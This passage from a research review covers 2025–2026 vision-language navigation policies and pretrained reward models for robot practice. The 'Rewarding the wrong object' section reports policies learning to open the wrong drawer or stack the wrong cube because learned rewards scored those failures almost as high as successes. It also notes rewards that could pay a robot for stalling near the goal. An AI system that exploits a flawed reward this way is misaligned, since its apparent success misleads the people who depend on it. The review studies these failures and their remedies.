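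### Navigation policies in 2025 and 2026

Policies have improved a great deal since Zhou and Small's cloned policy. Recent work mostly uses R2R-CE, a version of R2R in which the agent moves through a 3D model of the building in small steps instead of jumping between viewpoints. Results on R2R-CE are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

In *GroundingVLN*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model to output the next action as a dominant approach. They compiled each system's success rate in the unseen buildings, in percent, and its number of training samples. One route supplies many samples.

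| System | Success in unseen buildings | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| NaVILA (2025) | 54.0 | 13.1 million |
| StreamVLN (2025) | 56.9 | About 26.3 million |
| AwareVLN (2026) | 65.4 | 15.0 million |
| ABot-N0 (2026) | 66.4 | 21.9 million |
| GroundingVLN without reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 188,000 |
| GroundingVLN | 69.9 | 188,000 |

Most of this data records what an expert did. For example, 16.9 million of ABot-N0's samples come from expert trajectories, and the other 5.0 million are examples of reasoning. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports 57.5 percent for a model trained jointly on robot manipulation and navigation. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports 71.1 percent, the best result among the systems it compares that use several camera views.

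A model can achieve a moderate result without such large collections. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports 53.3 percent for a model with 2 billion parameters that used only standard navigation datasets. The model's training included states it had reached itself, as in Anderson and colleagues' student forcing.

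These results suggest that the clone's 8.5 percent in the simulated houses is not typical of what a policy can do in a new building. They don't show that policies transfer better than rewards, because no agent in the benchmark results takes a learned reward into the new building and optimizes it there. The pretrained models also have an advantage over LC-RL and its clone, because although the buildings are new to them, they have already learned from other images what couches and staircases look like.

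Li and colleagues' own system, GroundingVLN, uses reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. The model marks the point in the camera image where the robot should go next. The main part of the reward scores this point p by its position relative to a reference route:

Q(p) = λ₁ exp(−d² / 2σ₁²) + λ₂ exp(−Δ² / 2σ₂²) + λ₃ exp(−e² / 2σ₃²)

Here d is the point's distance from the route, Δ is how far it is ahead of or behind the intended progress along the route, and e is its distance from the intended stopping place for that move. The weights λ and widths σ are constants. The reward from these terms is λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ when d, Δ and e are all zero, and 61 percent of that when each is off by one σ. Other terms reward the right type of action, the right stage of the instruction and correctly located landmarks.

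Training with this reward raised success from 57.2 to 69.9 percent. However, the formula needs a reference route, which a robot in a new house doesn't have. Li and colleagues' reward can therefore improve the policy before deployment but, unlike Wang and colleagues' critic, can't guide practice afterwards. A hand-written reward suits R2R because the training data already include the routes, and a formula based on them can't mistake another room for the laundry room. One system doesn't show that the field generally prefers such rewards, though.

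The figure of 188,000 samples understates the resources behind GroundingVLN. It leaves out the pretraining of the 4-billion-parameter model, and Li and colleagues used a model about a hundred times larger to annotate the samples.

GroundingVLN also separates interpreting the instruction from finding a path, and this separation was the main argument for transferring a reward. The vision-language model chooses where to go next. A conventional planner builds a map from depth-camera images as the robot moves, then searches the map for a path. So a policy can gain some of the same advantage without a learned reward or a map made in advance.

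This division may matter more outside the simulator. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) tested navigation systems in ten real scenes. The success rate of a single model using only an ordinary colour camera fell from 61 percent in simulation to 22 percent in the real scenes. A hierarchical system, which splits the task between levels, reached 51 percent in the real scenes.

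## Pretrained vision-language models as the reward in new scenes

LC-RL's network had to learn from scratch what "bowl" means. Robotics researchers now usually start from a pretrained vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text what bowls look like. They train it to estimate how far a task has progressed or whether it has succeeded, using videos paired with instructions. They then freeze the model and use its estimates as the reward while a robot practises a new task or works in a new scene.

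Most of these rewards are trained without IRL, by fitting the model's output to a label. The label may be a progress value, a score or a judgement of which of two videos is better. Training never computes how an agent would behave under the current reward, so unlike in LC-RL, a good fit doesn't imply that planning with the reward reproduces the expert's behaviour. A progress model can fit its training videos perfectly and still give high scores to behaviour that none of them contains.

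Training the reward model requires no map, dynamics or record of the expert's actions, so it can use much more data. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts.

### From videos to a progress reward

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) aim to teach a robot new tasks from instructions alone. They first collect about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 other tasks in the scene where the robot will work. They then add roughly 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data.

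The reward R(o₁…ₜ, z) takes the instruction z and all the images up to time t. In a video of T frames, the correct output at frame t is t/T, so after four frames of a ten-frame video the target is 0.4. The program also pairs each instruction with an unrelated video o′, for which the target is always 0. The loss is

L = Σ (R(o₁…ₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σ R(o′₁…ₜ, z)².

The demonstrations contain only successes, so a network trained on them might raise its estimate over time whatever the robot does. To prevent this, the program plays some videos forward and then partly backward. Suppose the robot grasps a cup at frame 6 of 10 and the program then rewinds three frames. The network's targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The edited video looks like the robot grasped the cup and then dropped it, so it serves as an example of failure that nobody had to record.

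Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested whether the reward correctly ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new simulated tasks. The correlation with the correct ranking was 0.82, but only 0.56 without rewinding. They marked only the first frame's position, because the network could otherwise estimate progress from the frame numbers.

The demonstrations, labelled with the learned reward, also train a policy through offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data instead of new attempts. The robot then practises the new task while the frozen model scores each moment. A person resets the scene and signals success, and this signal adds a bonus and ends the attempt.

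The bonus is meant to compensate for noise in the learned reward, but it also discourages stalling. Finishing the task ends the rewards, so without the bonus a robot could collect more by stopping just short of the goal and receiving a high progress reward at every step.

In simulation, the test tasks looked like the training tasks but required new movements. After 100,000 steps of practice, the typical success rate on eight such tasks was 79 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the best competing reward. The pretrained policy almost never succeeded without practice, and practice with only the success bonus didn't help.

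On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. With the competing reward, success rose only from 8 to 10 percent. Two of the tasks were of a kind included in training. The other three added visual clutter, a new arrangement of objects, or new wording, such as "put the fruit-colored object in the box".

These results concern new tasks more than new places. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues left out the demonstrations from the target scene, the ranking correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18, even with the 356,000 other trajectories. The reward also did poorly on a dish-scrubbing task that needed two arms and in which the sponge was partly hidden from the camera. It didn't help when the starting policy confidently performed the wrong task, because unlearning that behaviour took too long.

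### A policy and a reward from the same demonstrations

A more direct comparison comes from Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters on two objectives at once: behavioural cloning and predicting the number of steps remaining until the goal. If d(o, g) is the expected number of steps from observation o to goal g, the reward is

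r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

For example, if a push brings a block from 20 steps away to 17, the reward is 3. If the next push knocks it back to 30 steps away, the reward is −13. Standing still gives a reward of 0, so there is no incentive to stall. An attempt ends automatically when d falls below a small threshold.

The negative of d is the value of a state for the demonstrators, so the reward is partly potential-based shaping, plus a preference for states from which they finish quickly. The reward depends on what happens rather than on the action chosen, so it can't simply repeat the policy. But it does reflect how long things took in the training scenes, so if an unfamiliar obstacle blocks the way to the goal, the model may still predict that only a few steps remain.

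Most of the experiments used a robot arm that pushes blocks around a tabletop, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". The policy first learned from the demonstrations and then practised, while a separate, frozen copy of the model provided the reward. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What was new | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice |
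|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (real robots, familiar tasks) | 62–63 | 87–88 | About 20 hours on three or four robots |
| A simulator, after training on real robots | 22 | 59 | 3 percent more episodes |
| A banana instead of blocks | 63 | 85 | About 8 hours on two robots |

The banana test required new behaviour as well as recognition of a new object, because a badly aimed push makes a banana spin instead of move forward. The starting policy in that test had already practised with blocks, so its 63 percent is not the result of cloning alone.

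Robot time spent on practice could instead be used to collect more demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two uses on the block-pushing tasks. Adding 10 percent more robot time for practice raised the success rate from 45 to 75 percent, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60 percent.

The reward's usefulness depended heavily on pretraining. In one experiment, every policy started from the pretrained model, but some practised with a reward model that had the same architecture and random initial weights. With small sets of demonstrations, those policies barely improved. Even with the pretrained reward model, success could peak and then fall as practice continued.

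The experiments compare a policy with a policy plus a reward. As with the navigation agent of Wang, Huang and colleagues, the cloned policy already succeeded often enough for the reward to reinforce its successes. The experiments don't show that a reward alone could replace the policy.

### Reward models for many robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a robot's complete attempt at a task from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Public robot data consists mostly of successes, so they created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short to represent partial progress. Training their smaller model without these artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

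They then used the larger model as a fixed reward for a robot arm on two tasks, in settings that were not in the training data. Each policy trained for 6,000 steps, which amounted to at least 86 attempts. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 trials.

| Reward during practice | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
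| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Human judgment | 75 | 90 |

Human judgments served as a nearly perfect reward, so the results with them show how much this amount of practice could improve the policy. RoboReward produced most of that improvement. With 20 trials, its 25-point shortfall against human judgments on the monkey task is about 1.7 standard errors, but its gain over the unpractised policy is too large to be due to chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 dates from 2025, so its weaker results are a poor guide to how well newer general-purpose models would perform.

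Liang and colleagues trained their model, Robometer, on comparisons as well as progress labels, so that it also predicts which of two videos carries out the instruction better. The comparisons let them use failed attempts even when nobody has recorded how far the robot got. On videos from scenes outside the training data, the rank correlation between Robometer's rewards and the true quality of attempts was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well.

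The reward was tested with π0, a general instruction-following policy. π0 generates its actions from random noise, and practice changed the noise it received but not the policy itself. The reward therefore had to pick out good behaviour among actions π0 could already produce.

On a single-stage task, π0 succeeded 20 percent of the time when used directly. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it reached 85 percent with Robometer as the reward and 55 percent with RoboReward's smaller model. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 percent, while RoboReward did not improve it. The reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to reset the scene.

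This experiment tests the policy before and after it practices the same tasks, and the gain is large for so little practice. Each success rate is based on 20 trials, as in RoboReward.

### Rewarding the wrong object

Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's poorer results to its false positives. It often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer makes a similar error.

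Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before practice, it succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and wrongly opened the upper drawer in 14.1 percent. Practice with Robometer's frozen reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Practice with RoboReward raised them by 5.9 and 11.6 points. Practice with the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures nearly unchanged.

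The policies behaved similarly on a real robot, without further training. The table gives percentages of 120 trials.

| Reward used in simulation | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3 | 10.8 |

The success rate alone would have suggested that Robometer's reward was working, and the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. When the failure involved a wrong drawer, it did so only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. The overall figure was high because about five in six failures were of other kinds, in which the robot achieved little and scored low.

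Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for reinforcement learning that penalizes departures from the initial policy:

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Here p₀ is the initial policy's probability of a trajectory, and a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the initial one. The formula resembles the maximum-entropy model of the expert. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average reward of all the outcomes it can replace.

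In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt receives the average score for its type and β = 0.5, successes rise from 17 to 30 percent of attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts also rise, from 14 to 23 percent, despite scoring slightly lower than successes, while other failures become less common.

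In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a cube of nearly the same colour beside it. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer favoured one position over the other. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent when the wrong cube was in the favoured position, and reduced them to zero when the cubes were swapped. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results before training.

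These findings qualify the large gains Liang and colleagues measured but don't contradict them. Robometer's training included videos paired with instructions for different tasks, which teach it to reject a video of a robot pouring water when the instruction is to open a drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action performed on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Remedies

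A designer can use the same theory to test a reward model before the robot practices. The robot attempts the task with its initial policy, someone labels the failures, and the reward model scores every attempt. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with, practice is likely to make those failures more common. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training.

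To correct the reward, they used the simulator to put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, then scored new images of the scene. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earned no reward. In the cube task, this eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 percent. The method can't be used directly for practice on a physical robot, because it requires a simulator that can reset individual objects.

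Simpler corrections failed. More cautious training only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved also penalized successful attempts, because the robot often nudged the other drawers. A stricter threshold for success, like the one in *VLAW*, is unlikely to help with this error, because RoboReward gave wrong-drawer attempts and successful ones the same average score, 0.95.

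Other errors can prevent success altogether. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, an agent practised a nut-assembly task with rewards from a vision-language model that had no task-specific guidance. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

Reward models can also score the same trajectory differently when someone paraphrases the instruction, as *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model write five to ten more instructions for each training task. Across four wordings of each new task, their reward's average correlation with progress was 0.74, compared with 0.52 without the extra instructions.

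### Policies used directly in unseen homes

The alternative is a policy that works in a new home without any practice. *π0.5* (2025) tested such a policy in three real homes absent from its training data. The robots put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. They succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home, but three homes are a small sample.

The variety of the training data appears to matter. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, reports that in tests with familiar kinds of object or task, the policy followed the instruction 86 percent of the time and succeeded 83 percent of the time. When trained without data from robots in many other homes, it followed the instruction only 66 percent of the time. Leaving out the general web data did not change the instruction-following rate.

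*π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a newer policy that extends this to more tasks. It follows varied instructions in unseen environments, including multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the policy folded T-shirts with 80 percent success on a robot for which the company had collected no folding data. The policy also matched the company's earlier specialist policies for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, each of which had needed reinforcement learning.

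These are the developer's own results, and they don't establish whether practice with a learned reward would improve the policies further. The gains with π0, which started at 20 percent, suggest that it could when a policy often fails. A policy that already succeeds on most tasks has less room to improve, and a reward that confuses two drawers could do it more harm.
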